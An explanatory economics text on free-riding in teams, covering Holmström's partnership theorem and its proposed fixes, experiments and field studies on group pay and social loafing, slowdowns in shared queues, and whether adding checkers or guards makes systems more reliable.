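Suppose two partners, Ann and Ben, should each put in 1 unit of work, for a joint output of 2. If Ann puts in only 0.9, output falls to 1.9 and she saves effort worth 0.095. To deter her, the pay rule must cut her pay by at least 0.095 when output is 1.9. Ben could have caused the same shortfall and saved the same effort, so the rule must cut his pay by at least 0.095 too. Their total pay must therefore fall by at least 0.19. If the rule always pays out everything the firm earns, total pay falls by only 0.1, so at least one of them gains by slacking.

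The general argument has the same steps. Write *x*\* for output when everybody works the best amount, and s_j(x) for partner *j*'s pay when output is *x*. Any partner could slack just enough to lower output by a small amount ε. For nobody to want to, every partner's pay must satisfy

s_j(x\*) − s_j(x\* − ε) ≥ the effort that j saves.

Summed over all *n* partners, the left-hand side is exactly ε because of budget balance. On the right, each partner saves almost exactly ε, because at the best level of effort the last bit of work costs the partner who does it as much as it adds to output. The right-hand side therefore sums to nearly *n* × ε, which would have to be no more than ε, and that is impossible with two or more partners.

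The proof assumes that every partner has some useful work to do, that effort can vary by small degrees, and that partners care only about their average pay, not about risk. The first assumption matters because, as Stole (1993) points out in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, if one partner ideally does nothing, the others can make that person the firm's owner, who keeps whatever is left after paying them.

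### Nothing unless the target is met

Holmström's solution was to give up budget balance, the requirement that the team's members share all of its output. Ann and Ben could agree that each receives 1 if output reaches 2 and that both receive nothing if it falls short. If Ben works 1, Ann ends up with 0.5 by doing the same. If she works 0.9, she earns nothing for her effort and ends up with −0.405. Her own effort now determines whether they are paid. As long as both work 1, the firm reaches the target and forfeits nothing.

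Everyone idling is also an equilibrium. If Ann expects Ben to do nothing, she would have to produce 2 by herself, at a cost of 2, to earn 1, so she does better to stay idle. The same is true for Ben if he expects Ann to idle. The lift that needs two people can fail in the same way.

There are lopsided equilibria too. Each partner is willing to work up to about 1.41, beyond which the effort outweighs the pay. If Ben is sure that Ann will work only 0.6, his best reply is to work 1.4, which gives him a net gain of 0.02 and her one of 0.82. In a firm of ten with a target of 10, two partners could do nothing while the other eight worked 1.25 each. Clients would still get all the work they should, and the free-riding would affect only who did it. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows more generally that a partner who expects a colleague to slack may either slack too or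 work harder to make up for it.

The partners may also not carry out a threat to throw away their output if it misses the target. In a 2005 textbook chapter, *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen doubts that a team would throw away an output of 99 because it had aimed for 100. Once the work is done, every member would rather abandon the agreement and share the 99, so they need an outsider who will insist on taking the output.

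Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have outside owners. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had explained firms as a way to monitor people who work in teams. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* contrasts the two views. On Holmström's account, shareholders who never monitor the workers are still useful, because they can take the profit that must not go to the workers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper for that year's economics prize, adds that the same reasoning may explain why firms look for outside finance.

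An outsider who keeps the output when the team misses its target benefits when the team fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this can make the scheme not credible. Suppose Ann and Ben's owner secretly offers Ben 1 to work 0.9 instead of 1. Output is 1.9, so the owner owes no wages and keeps 0.9 after paying Ben. Ben ends up with 0.595 instead of 0.5, and Ann is paid nothing. Eswaran and Kotwal took this to be why firms rely much more on supervisors than on all-or-nothing targets, although supervision uses resources and a target doesn't. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when the outsider would be tempted to cheat and designed a way of paying the outsider that removes the temptation.

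### Ways to keep the money in the firm

Other economists relaxed the theorem's assumptions. Rasmusen dropped the one that partners don't mind risk. Suppose Ann and Ben share the income equally if it reaches 2 and toss a coin if it doesn't. The loser pays the winner a fine of 5, and the winner also keeps all the income. If the income is 1.9, one of them loses 5 and the other gains 6.9. That averages 0.95 each, so a partner who doesn't mind risk still gains by slacking a little. A partner who hates risk would much rather have 1 for certain. The threat of the coin toss works if the partners dislike risk enough or can afford a large enough fine, even though all the money stays with the two of them.

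In larger teams, the lottery can be a "scapegoat" contract, in which one member drawn at random pays and the rest share the proceeds, or a "massacre" contract, in which everyone pays except one random winner, who takes everything. Rasmusen proved that if any balanced contract gets the best effort from identical risk-averse partners, the massacre contract does too, because no other gamble is as risky. The partners could still agree to call off the draw after a bad result. To prevent this, Rasmusen proposes holding it after everyone has worked but before anyone knows the output. Anyone who objects at that point must have slacked, because the lottery does not affect a team that has hit its target.

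Legros and Matthews (1993; a 1992 version is titled *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*) challenged the assumption that output can't reveal who slacked. Suppose three partners can each only work or not work, and the firm loses a different amount depending on who stays idle. The partners can then identify the idler from the size of the loss and make that person pay a fine to the other two. Stole notes that the partners only need to identify one person who didn't slack, because that person can collect fines from everyone else.

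The problem also disappears in weakest-link tasks, where the best level of effort is an equilibrium. But Hirshleifer's correction showed that any lower level is also an equilibrium if the partners all expect it of one another.

Legros and Matthews also found that partners can come very close to the best result in many ordinary firms if one of them occasionally does something wasteful on purpose. Stole works this out for Ann and Ben's firm. Ann usually works 1, but one time in a hundred she does nothing and one time in a hundred she works 2. Ben always works 1. Ann's pay exactly compensates her for her effort, whatever she does, so she is willing to follow this routine. Ben gets the rest of the income. If he slacks on a day when Ann does nothing, output falls below 1, which can't happen when he works, and he must pay her a fine of about 25. The whole firm normally earns 2. The pair lose only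 1 per cent of the possible surplus, but to halve that loss they must roughly double the fine. Stole also considers the behaviour unnatural, and Ann earns nothing on balance and has no reason of her own to stick to the right frequencies.

A team can get round the theorem more practically by measuring more than one thing. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition under which a balanced rule can almost always get the best effort, even when the partners can't owe large fines. If each member chooses a single level of effort, a team of three or more needs only two separate measures of output, and a pair needs three. For example, the manager of three cooks might record how fast the kitchen serves and how many plates come back. A slow chopper and a careless fryer would worsen those two figures in different proportions.

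Two teams can also balance their budgets jointly. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes that the team that contributes less pay the other in proportion to the gap between them. With two teams of two, a payment equal to the gap is enough. If Ann produces one more unit, she gets half of it, plus half of the extra unit that the other pair now owes hers, so she gains a full unit. The best level of effort becomes a dominant strategy, and contributions in the laboratory almost reached it. For teams of ten, however, the payment would have to be nine times the gap, which could alarm members when luck affects results.

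### What colleagues think

Partners may also work because they don't want their colleagues to think badly of them. Edward Kandel and Edward Lazear's *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992) adds this to the model as an extra penalty for slacking.

Suppose that in the firm of ten, each partner suffers a loss of 0.2 for every unit by which their effort falls short of 1. Each extra unit of effort now brings 0.1 in income and 0.2 in relief, so each partner works 0.3 instead of 0.1. The firm's clients get three times as much work, but each partner's payoff rises only from 0.095 to 0.115, because although the partners earn more, they still fall short by 0.7 and feel bad about it.

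Kandel and Lazear separate guilt, which people feel even if nobody finds out, from shame, which they feel only if somebody sees. Members can free-ride by leaving it to others to watch their colleagues, just as players in the token game could leave punishment to others.

Keeping a team together helps reduce free-riding, because members who repeat a task can punish a slacker later by slacking in turn. Arya, Fellingham and Glover (1997), in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, give an example in which a firm could measure each manager separately but does best to make each one's pay depend on both managers' results. Joint pay gives each manager a reason to monitor the other and a way to punish slacking.

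Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009), in *Peers at Work*, found signs of shame among supermarket cashiers. The cashiers earned an hourly wage, so a slow one left more customers for the others. They sped up slightly when a fast colleague came on shift, whereas a free-rider would be expected to slow down. When their colleagues were usually 10 per cent faster, they worked about 1.5 per cent faster. The effect came from fast colleagues who could see them, and not from those they could see but who faced away. This points to shame because guilt or simple imitation would not depend on being watched.

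### Group pay in the laboratory

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested the theory on 408 students at New York University. Under their basic rule, each member of a group of six chose an effort between 0 and 100 and paid a cost equal to the effort squared divided by 100. The group's output was the sum of their efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40. Each unit sold for 1.5, and the six shared the revenue equally. The best effort for the group was 75 each, but a selfish player would choose 12.5, a sixth of that, whatever the others did.

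In the first round, average effort was about 35, nearly three times the level predicted for selfish players but less than half the optimal level. By the 25th round it had fallen to 18.6 and was still drifting down. This looks much like the decline in gifts in the token game.

Nalbantian and Schotter then tried an all-or-nothing target of 450, which the group would hit on average if everyone chose 75. In theory, this makes 75 an equilibrium despite the random element. But even if everyone works that hard, bad luck makes the group miss the target about half the time and forfeit its revenue. Each member can expect only 3.5 after the cost of effort, compared with 17.2 when everybody slacks under equal sharing. Members would therefore be better off under equal sharing, while whoever keeps the forfeited revenue gains from their extra work.

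When two groups of six competed and the one with less output had to pay the other, they produced more than under any of the target schemes. Holmström had argued that competition is useful only for the information it gives about effort, for example when all the competitors face the same bad luck and comparing them cancels it out. Here each group had its own random number, so the comparison cancelled nothing. Competition may have worked better than the target schemes because the competing groups shared everything they earned between them, and each member could expect about 56 if everybody chose 75.

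Nalbantian and Schotter found that supervision also produced high effort, but only when the chance of inspection was high. Workers could earn 112.5, but this dropped to 18.75 if an inspector caught them putting in less than 75 units of effort. A worker does better to comply if the chance of inspection is 70 per cent, but to do nothing if it is 30 per cent.

Groups that had first spent 25 rounds sharing revenue equally worked less under the later schemes than groups that started with those schemes. A better bonus may therefore bring disappointing results for a while, because team members have already learned what to expect of each other.

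### Group pay at work

Group pay is so common among firms that it is hard to reconcile with the theory. Nalbantian and Schotter report that the number of registered profit-sharing plans in the United States rose from 2,113 in 1945 to 490,000 in 1991. Most of the field studies they review found that group pay raised productivity, though many of those studies did not control for other differences between the firms or for the possibility that firms share profits because they are doing well.

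Medical partnerships fit the theory better. Martin Gaynor and Paul Gertler (1995), in *Moral Hazard and Risk Spreading in Partnerships*, found that American physicians in group practices saw fewer patients when the practice pooled more of its revenue. Physicians who were more averse to risk also chose more pooling, as one would expect if they saw it as insurance against a bad month. They may have accepted that everyone would work a little less in exchange for a steadier income. Fewer visits also need not mean worse care for each patient.

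In *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (2003), Barton Hamilton, Jack Nickerson and Hideo Owan studied a Californian garment factory over three years as it moved its sewing workers from individual to team piece rates. Each piece a worker sewed now earned that worker only a fraction of what it had before, so the theory predicts a fall in output, but productivity rose by 14 per cent on average.

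The early teams gained most, partly because the most productive workers tended to join first, many of them taking a pay cut. Among teams of equal average ability, those with a wider mix of abilities produced more, which suggests that the fast workers taught or pushed the slow ones. Unlike workers on the old production line, team members could also help one another when work piled up at one machine. The study therefore did not test team pay on its own, but it does show that the gains from working together can outweigh the losses from free-riding. Holmström's model leaves out most of those gains, because each partner in it works alone on an effort that nobody else can see or improve.

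Competition between real teams has had mixed effects. *Team Incentives* (2013) reports a firm experiment in which a prize tournament between teams raised average productivity by 24 per cent, while incentives based only on rank lowered it by 14 per cent. The prizes raised productivity only in the most productive teams, and the rankings lowered it only in the least productive. The paper's explanation is that strong team incentives can displace the benefit people get from working alongside those they have social ties with.

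### Pulling on a rope

People also do less in groups when no money is at stake. In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard men could pull on a rope. A man pulling alone managed about 85 kilograms on average. In groups of seven each man's share was 65 kilograms, and in groups of fourteen it was 61.

The men in the groups may have pulled less hard, or they may have pulled just as hard but at slightly different moments and angles. Ringelmann thought poor coordination was the main cause. The difference matters to anyone managing such a team, because threats and bonuses won't help people who are already pulling hard and only need someone to call out the rhythm.

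To separate reduced effort from poor coordination, Alan Ingham and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, blindfolded people and put them at the front of a rope, with actors behind them who only pretended to pull. Because only one person was really pulling, any drop in force had to come from reduced effort. People pulled about 10 per cent less hard when they believed one other person was helping and about 15 per cent less when they believed two were, and further helpers made little difference.

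Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, measured how loudly people shouted alone and in groups, and called the drop in effort social loafing. People wore blindfolds and headphones, so they couldn't hear whether anybody was shouting with them. When they believed they were in a pair, they made 82 per cent as much noise as when alone, and when they believed they were in a group of six, 74 per cent. In real groups, noise per person fell to 66 per cent in pairs and 36 per cent in sixes. So in groups of six, 26 points of the 64-point loss came from people trying less hard, and the other 38 came from voices that didn't combine well.

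The effect is real but modest compared with what the theory of partnerships predicts, which is that people in a group of six do a sixth of what they should. The comparison is loose, since the shouters weren't paid more for shouting louder. But it suggests that people in a group are still willing to do a job as asked, even when they have no financial reason to try.

In *Social Loafing* (1993), Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of this kind and found an average drop in effort of 0.44 standard deviations, so the typical person working in a group tried less hard than about two-thirds of people working alone. Several findings look like free-riding, since people loafed more when they expected their partners to do well and when their own contribution merely duplicated someone else's. Loafing also largely disappeared when somebody could measure each person's work, which looks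 more like a concern with being seen, as among the cashiers. It was weaker among friends and on tasks that people cared about. Most of the experiments gave strangers a short and rather pointless task in a laboratory, so they probably overstate how much people loaf beside colleagues they know.

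## Do workers slow down when they serve a shared queue?

Unlike people pulling a rope together, cashiers, call-centre agents and emergency doctors each serve customers who need only one of them, and whoever works slowly leaves more customers to colleagues. Managers can have customers wait in one line for whoever is free (a pooled queue) or in a separate line for each server (a dedicated queue).

### Why one line should beat two

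Suppose Ann and Ben run two supermarket tills. Each takes 4 minutes on average to serve a customer, and a new customer arrives at each till every 5 minutes on average, so each cashier is busy 80 per cent of the time. Arrivals and service times both vary at random. If customers stay in the line they first join, they spend an average of 20 minutes waiting and being served, according to queueing theory. If everybody waits in one line, the average drops to 11 minutes, although neither cashier works any faster.

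The gain comes from avoiding the moments when Ann has nothing to do while three people wait for Ben, because with one line no cashier is idle while a customer waits. *Incentivizing Resource Pooling* also attributes the benefit of pooling to idle servers taking jobs from loaded ones. But the calculation assumes that Ann and Ben each work as fast with one line as with two.

### Who gains when one cashier speeds up

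When Ann is busy 80 per cent of the time, she has 12 idle minutes an hour. If she works 5 per cent faster, she gains 2.3 idle minutes an hour with her own queue but only 1.3 with a shared queue, because finishing early often brings her the next customer sooner. Ben gains 1.0 minute without working any faster, since Ann now serves some customers who would have come to him. If she slows down instead, part of the burden falls on Ben.

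Gopalakrishnan, Doroudi and colleagues (2014), in *Routing and Staffing when Servers are Strategic*, built a model around this incentive. Each server earns a fixed wage and chooses a speed μ to maximise

share of time idle − c(μ),

where c(μ) is the burden of working at that speed. Their equations imply that, for a small increase in speed, a server in a pool of *n* keeps this fraction of the idle time that the same effort would earn with a dedicated queue:

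1 − (share of time busy) + (chance that a customer has to wait)/n.

For servers who are busy 80 per cent of the time, the fraction is 56 per cent in a pool of two and 24 per cent in a pool of ten. It approaches 20 per cent in very large pools, because a server who finishes sooner gets to rest only when no customer is waiting.

To see how much this can matter, suppose the burden of effort grows with the cube of speed, at a rate that would lead Ann and Ben each to take 4 minutes per customer if they had their own queues.

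| Arrangement | Minutes per customer | Each cashier busy | Customer's average time at the checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two queues | 4.0 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| One queue, speed unchanged | 4.0 | 80% | 11 minutes |
| One queue, each chooses a speed | 4.7 | 94% | 44 minutes |

Ann and Ben also end up worse off, because each saves effort they value at about 6 idle minutes an hour but loses nearly 9 idle minutes. Each would prefer that both keep to 4 minutes per customer, but neither gains by doing so alone. The figures depend heavily on the assumed burden of effort, and the model leaves out pride, performance pay and sympathy for people in the queue.

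### Routing rules and spare staff

When several servers are idle, sending the next customer to the fastest one penalizes speed, even though it looks efficient. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that with two servers, neither this rule nor always choosing the slowest has an equilibrium in which both work at the same speed. The likely reason is that a tiny change in speed determines who gets the customer, so each server wants to be slightly slower than the other under the first rule and slightly faster under the second.

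Call centres often send the next customer to the server who has been idle longest, because this seems fair. Any rule that depends only on the order in which servers became idle, including this one, gives the same equilibrium as choosing at random. A mild bias towards the slower server does better. Under one such rule, if Ann is 10 per cent faster than Ben and both are idle, Ben gets the next customer 55 per cent of the time. In the example above, this rule would cut customers' time at the checkout from 44 minutes to 40, which is still twice as long as with two queues.

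Extra staff have a larger effect. The standard staffing rule adds spare servers in proportion to the square root of the workload, so if work for 100 servers needs 10 spares, work for 10,000 needs only 100. In a very large system, this leaves servers with almost no idle time as a reward for speed. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show that no equilibrium speed then keeps up with demand, and that the number of spare servers has to grow in proportion to the workload. In their model, the cheapest workable staffing leaves each server idle a third of the time if the burden of effort is proportional to speed, and a fifth of the time if it grows with the cube of speed. They note that servers might work harder than this if they valued idle time more as it became scarcer.

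### Supermarket tills

Wang and Zhou, in *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, studied a Shanghai supermarket where tills with their own queues alternated with pairs of tills that shared a queue. They combined security video with till records for 4,305 transactions over two days in June 2014. The store assigned cashiers to tills at random, and customers bought similar baskets at both kinds of till.

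For queues of the same length, service took about 10.7 per cent longer at the shared tills. Cashiers sped up when more people were waiting, and the shared queues tended to be longer, probably because customers knew that they moved faster. This reduced the net slowdown to 6.9 per cent. The cashiers earned a small bonus for each transaction, which gave them a reason to compete for customers in a shared queue, but their reasons to slow down evidently outweighed it.

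Wang and Zhou attribute the slowdown to social loafing. They inferred this by ruling out other causes, but at least one remains. They counted service as starting when the previous customer left, so the measured time included any seconds the next customer spent noticing which till was free. The average difference was only 3.6 seconds before adjusting for other factors, on transactions of about 77 seconds.

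### A laboratory result that did not replicate

Masha Shunko, Julie Niederhoff and Yaroslav Rosokha reported a similar slowdown in *Humans Are Not Machines* (2018). In their experiment, each participant worked as a cashier alongside three simulated ones, ringing up carts of five items by moving sliders to the right prices. Among 113 online workers on flat pay, the median time per cart was 15.6 seconds with separate queues and 18.0 seconds with a single shared queue. Cashiers on flat pay also worked more slowly when they couldn't see how long the queue was.

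*Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes two repetitions of the comparison between queues, with 246 and 252 online workers. In one, the median time was 21.7 seconds with separate queues and 21.9 seconds with a single queue. In the other, the medians were 24.6 and 24.2 seconds, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The new participants were much slower overall, and Long and Tong suggest they probably faced longer queues, which might have changed how they responded. The repetitions are good evidence against a slowdown as large as the original 15 per cent. They provide little evidence about a slowdown of the size Wang and Zhou found, about 1.6 seconds here, because the margin of error in each comparison was larger than that.

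### Doctors who appear busy

People can also slow down to influence who gets the next job. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give the example of academics who review papers quickly and so receive more papers to review. David Chan found the same incentive in an emergency department where two doctors worked in each treatment area, or "pod". In one pod, a triage nurse, who sorts arriving patients, assigned each patient to a doctor. In the other, the nurse sent patients to the pod and the two doctors decided who would take each one. The nurse-managed pod later switched to the self-managed system, and the same doctors worked in both.

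In *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*, a 2014 draft of the study, Chan estimated that doctors were 11 to 15 per cent faster in the self-managed system. He found no difference in the quality of care, its cost or the treatments ordered. Chan concluded that under nurse management the doctors were "foot-dragging", or delaying discharges to look busy and avoid new patients.

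The main evidence is that patients in the nurse-managed pod stayed longer when more people were arriving at the department, even before anybody knew which pod the new arrivals would go to. This increase was as large as the whole difference between the two systems, and it did not occur in the self-managed pod. Foot-dragging also decreased when a colleague in the same pod could see what was going on. The published version, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (Chan, 2016), gives the same explanation.

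Chan's model shows why a sensible nurse cannot simply prevent this. Suppose two doctors each have one patient, whose case takes either 2 or 4 hours, and a third patient is equally likely to arrive at any moment between the second and fourth hour. The nurse can see only whether each doctor still has a patient. Suppose also that the harm from a delay grows with the square of its length, and that a doctor dislikes taking the third patient as much as keeping the current one 4 hours too long.

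If the nurse always prefers a doctor who looks free, a doctor with a 2-hour case will keep that patient for 4 hours and look just as busy as a colleague with a harder case. The nurse then can't tell which doctor is less busy. When one case is easy and the other hard, the third patient goes to the less busy doctor only half the time. If the nurse commits to choosing the free-looking doctor three times in four, the delay falls from 2 hours to 1, and the less busy doctor gets the patient 62.5 per cent of the time. Two doctors who can see each other's real workload can do better.

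Chan uses "free-riding" only for a doctor in the self-managed pod waiting for the other to pick up a patient first, much as people wait for someone else to answer an alarm. But foot-dragging is also free-riding in the broader sense, since the doctor leaves demanding work to colleagues but shares the credit when the department copes.

### When patients have a doctor before they have a bed

Chan found that work was faster when two doctors shared responsibility for incoming patients. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, found the reverse in a northern Californian emergency department. Before August 2008, waiting patients had no assigned doctor until a bed became free. Under the new system, the triage nurse assigned each patient to a doctor on arrival, and each doctor had a set of beds and two nurses. Song and colleagues compared records of 231,081 patients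 from before and after the change. Their control was a separate area for minor cases, where the system stayed the same.

The 2013 working paper estimated that patients' stays fell by 10 per cent, or 32 minutes for a typical case of medium severity. The published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* put the reduction at 17 per cent, or 39 minutes, of which only four minutes came from a shorter wait. The doctors did not seem to be skimping on care. In the working paper, patients' chances of having an X-ray or being admitted to a hospital ward did not change significantly, and deaths in the department became less likely.

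Free-riding probably explains little of this. The nurse assigned patients in a fixed rotation both before and after the change, so a slow doctor could not normally pass work to a faster one, an objection Wang and Zhou also raise. The exception came near the end of a shift, because doctors received no new patients in their last two hours. Under the old system, a doctor who worked slowly just before then could leave people in the waiting room for the next doctor. Song and colleagues found that after the change, discharges rose by 0.05 patients an hour more in the two hours before that cut-off than in the final two hours. This fits free-riding, but it amounts to only one extra patient in 20 hours.

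The published version instead emphasises ownership. Doctors who knew which waiting patients were theirs, and had their own beds to put them in, managed the flow of patients more actively. Under the old system, a bed that one doctor cleared went to the next doctor in the rotation. But the hospital changed the assignment of patients, beds and nurses together, so it is impossible to tell from the data which of these mattered. The new system also had a drawback that queueing theory predicts, as one doctor recalled that at first patients sometimes waited while a bed stood empty.

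The two hospitals' results may differ because a slow doctor had more to gain in one than in the other. Under Chan's nurse-managed system, patients had individual doctors, but a doctor could still avoid the next patient by looking busy. The rotation in the Californian department largely removed that possibility. Whether slowing down shifts work onto colleagues seems to matter more than whether the queue is shared.

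### Less feedback, or less concern for colleagues

People may also work more slowly in a shared queue because they have less idea of how much there is to do. Song, Armony and Roels (2024), in *Queue Configurations and Operational Performance*, tested this in two online experiments set in health care. People with their own queues again worked faster with no loss of quality, partly because they were less likely to underestimate how many customers they had.

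Feeling responsible for the people in the queue distracted participants from the person they were serving, so ownership had the opposite effect from the one the hospital study suggested. People who moved from a dedicated queue to a pooled one kept their speed and their awareness of the queue but lost their sense of ownership. If free-riding were the whole explanation, we would expect them to slow down once they could share the work. An employer who sees slower work after pooling might therefore speed it up more by showing staff how many people are waiting than by threatening to catch shirkers.

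How staff feel about their colleagues also affects how hard they work. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Lucchese found that emergency department employees do more unpaid overtime to discharge their patients promptly when this helps fellow employees, but not when it helps contractors. Selfish free-riders would do no unpaid overtime in either case.

In *Haste or Waste?*, Silver (2020) found that when emergency doctors worked with colleagues who made them speed up, they also ordered fewer tests, and more patients died as a result. Time spent on a patient is therefore a poor measure of service failure unless researchers also check what happened to the patient, as Song and colleagues tried to do.

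### When a shared queue is still better

Pooling can survive a good deal of slacking. Wang and Zhou calculated the break-even point for two queues. If ρ is the share of time that servers were busy before pooling, customers spend less time in the system afterwards only if servers keep more than this fraction of their old speed:

[1 − ρ + √((1 − ρ)² + 4ρ²)] / 2.

| Servers busy before pooling | Increase in service time that cancels the benefit |
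|---|---|
| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% |

When servers are rarely busy, customers hardly wait, so slower service is nearly the only effect of pooling they notice. When servers are almost always busy, even a small slowdown makes the queue much longer. If pooling always raised service times by 7 per cent, roughly the supermarket's net figure, it would save customers time only if the cashiers had been busy between about 7 and 86 per cent of the time before pooling.

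The comparison overstates the benefit of pooling because it assumes that people join a queue without looking at the others. Customers who pick the shortest line already get part of that benefit from separate queues, so pooling has a smaller gain to offset any slowdown. But if staff earn enough for each customer they serve, a shared queue gives them a reason to hurry, since a colleague may otherwise get the next sale.

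Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) show that pooling queues can leave customers worse off even when staff work at a constant speed, if those customers dislike waiting and decide whether to join after seeing the queue. The loss can grow with the size of the system. In some of their numerical examples, pooling removed more than 95 per cent of the benefit that customers got from the service.

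## Does adding a second or third checker prevent more failures?

Hospitals, airlines and power stations often give two people a job that one could do, so that each can catch what the other misses. The reasoning is that if a checker misses one fault in ten, two checkers who work independently will both miss one in a hundred, and three will all miss one in a thousand. Engineers rely on the same calculation when they fit spare pumps and back-up computers.

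The sum holds only if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated and each person checks as carefully as they would alone. Suppose that half the faults a checker misses are impossible for anyone to see, such as a drug that the manufacturer put in the wrong bottle. One checker lets through 10 per cent of faults, two let through 5.3 per cent, and no number of extra checkers can bring the figure below 5. Engineers call a single cause that defeats every safeguard a common-mode failure. Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), illustrates it with the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic systems so that one could fail safely. When the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in July 1989, the debris cut all three.

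Free-riding threatens the other condition, because a person who knows that a colleague will also check has less reason to take trouble.

### When checking takes effort

Suppose that Ann and her colleagues each inspect the same batches of medicine, and that each of them expects to lose *b* from a batch nobody checks. Checking a batch costs *c*. A person who checks catches a fault with probability *s*, and each person checks with probability *p*. Any one colleague therefore catches a fault with probability *sp*, and all *n* − 1 of Ann's colleagues miss it with probability (1 − sp)^(n − 1). Ann's check makes a difference only if they all miss the fault and she catches it. She is indifferent between checking and not checking when

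s(1 − sp)^(n − 1) = c/b.

This is the volunteer's dilemma with volunteers who sometimes fail, and it gives the earlier formula when *s* is 1. If the left-hand side is larger than *c*/*b* even when everybody checks, nobody gains by skipping the check, so everybody checks every time.

Let each check catch 90 per cent of faults and cost 5 per cent of the loss that it is meant to prevent.

| Checkers | Each checks | Faults that get through | Faults that would get through if everyone always checked |
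|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 85% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 57% | 2.7% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 31% | 4.0% | almost none |
| 100 | 3% | 5.4% | almost none |

A second checker reduces failures as much as the engineers' calculation predicts. Ben misses 10 per cent of faults and Ann would catch nine-tenths of those, so her check prevents 9 per cent of the loss and costs 5 per cent. But if Ben and a third checker, Carol, both always checked, they would together miss 1 per cent of faults, and Ann's check would prevent 0.9 per cent of the loss, less than it costs. All three therefore skip some checks, and slightly more faults get through than with two people. As the group grows, the failure rate rises towards *c*/(*bs*), which is 5.6 per cent here.

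In another equilibrium, two of the three always check and the third never does. The failure rate is then 1 per cent, but the third person does nothing to lower it.

The best number of checkers depends on how good the checks are and how much effort they take. If the effort of a check were equivalent to 0.5 per cent of the loss instead of 5, three people would all check every time, and one fault in a thousand would get through. If the effort were equivalent to 5 per cent but each check caught only half the faults, the failure rate would fall to 5.6 per cent with five checkers, then rise as more were added.

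Rare faults weaken the incentive to check, because each inspection is less likely to find one. Suppose the manufacturer improves and faults become ten times rarer. A check now costs half of the loss it could prevent, instead of a twentieth. Each of two checkers then inspects only 49 per cent of batches, and 31 per cent of faults get through instead of 1 per cent. Although there are a tenth as many faults, about three times as many reach patients. A lone checker would still inspect every batch and let through a third as many faults as the pair.

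In this model people either check or don't. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) instead lets each person choose how careful to be, with a lower miss rate taking more effort. Each person becomes less careful as the team grows, but the team may become more or less reliable. This depends on how quickly the effort of taking a little more care falls as people become less careful. If that effort falls by more than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in a person's miss rate, people ease off less, and a larger team lets fewer faults through. If it falls by less than 1 per cent, they ease off more, and a larger team lets more through. When people can only check or not check, that effort doesn't fall at all, because each check takes as much effort as the last, so extra checkers make the team less reliable once people have begun to skip checks.

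### Testers and weak points

Varian had in mind computer systems, whose security and reliability depend on the work of many programmers and administrators. Suppose that an untested program is certain to fail, that each hour of testing halves the chance of failure no matter who does it, and that an hour of testing costs 5. If a failure would cost each member of a team 100, the fourth hour is worth 6.25 to the person who does it and the fifth is worth about 3. Testing therefore stops after four hours, and the program fails 6 per cent of the time, whether the team has one member or ten. For ten people together, seven hours would be best, and would cut the failure rate to less than 1 per cent. This kind of testing lies exactly on Cheng's dividing line, where extra people neither help nor harm.

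A newcomer helps only if they care more about preventing failure, or find testing easier, than everyone already on the team. If someone who would lose 400 from a failure joins, that person does six hours of testing and the others stop. Varian adds that the wrong person may end up testing, because the member with the most to gain relative to the effort required is not always the one who can test with the least effort.

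Computer security can also be a weakest-link task, since one employee with a weak password may let an intruder into the whole network. Larger teams are more likely to include both somebody who finds it unusually easy to be careful and somebody who finds it unusually hard. In Varian's model, larger teams therefore make systems more reliable if reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, and less reliable if it depends on the lowest individual effort.

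The order in which people act also matters. Suppose Ann would lose 100 from a failure and Ben would lose 400. If both choose at once, Ben does six hours of testing. If Ben chooses first and Ann can see his choice, he does nothing, because he knows she will then do four hours for her own sake. He prefers a 6 per cent chance of failure with no work to a 1.6 per cent chance with six hours of work. Varian therefore recommends that the person with less to gain relative to cost choose first.

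Varian also finds that where efforts add up, it is enough to make the person who can test most cheaply liable for everyone else's losses. In the team of ten, a fine of 900 would get that person to do the full seven hours. Where the outcome depends on the lowest effort, everyone has to take care, so charging one person is not enough. For that case Varian proposes a negligence rule, under which anyone who falls below a set standard of care must compensate the others if the system fails.

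### More guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the risk of a successful attack. An added guard might be working for the attackers, managers who feel safer may take new risks, and guards may shirk because they trust one another to be alert.

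Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone and becomes 15 percentage points less effective with each colleague added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result depends on this assumption by replacing the fixed drop with a proportional one, in which each added guard makes the others 15 or 5 per cent less effective than they were. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption.

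| Guards | Each loses 15 points per colleague | Each loses 15 per cent per colleague | Each loses 5 per cent per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
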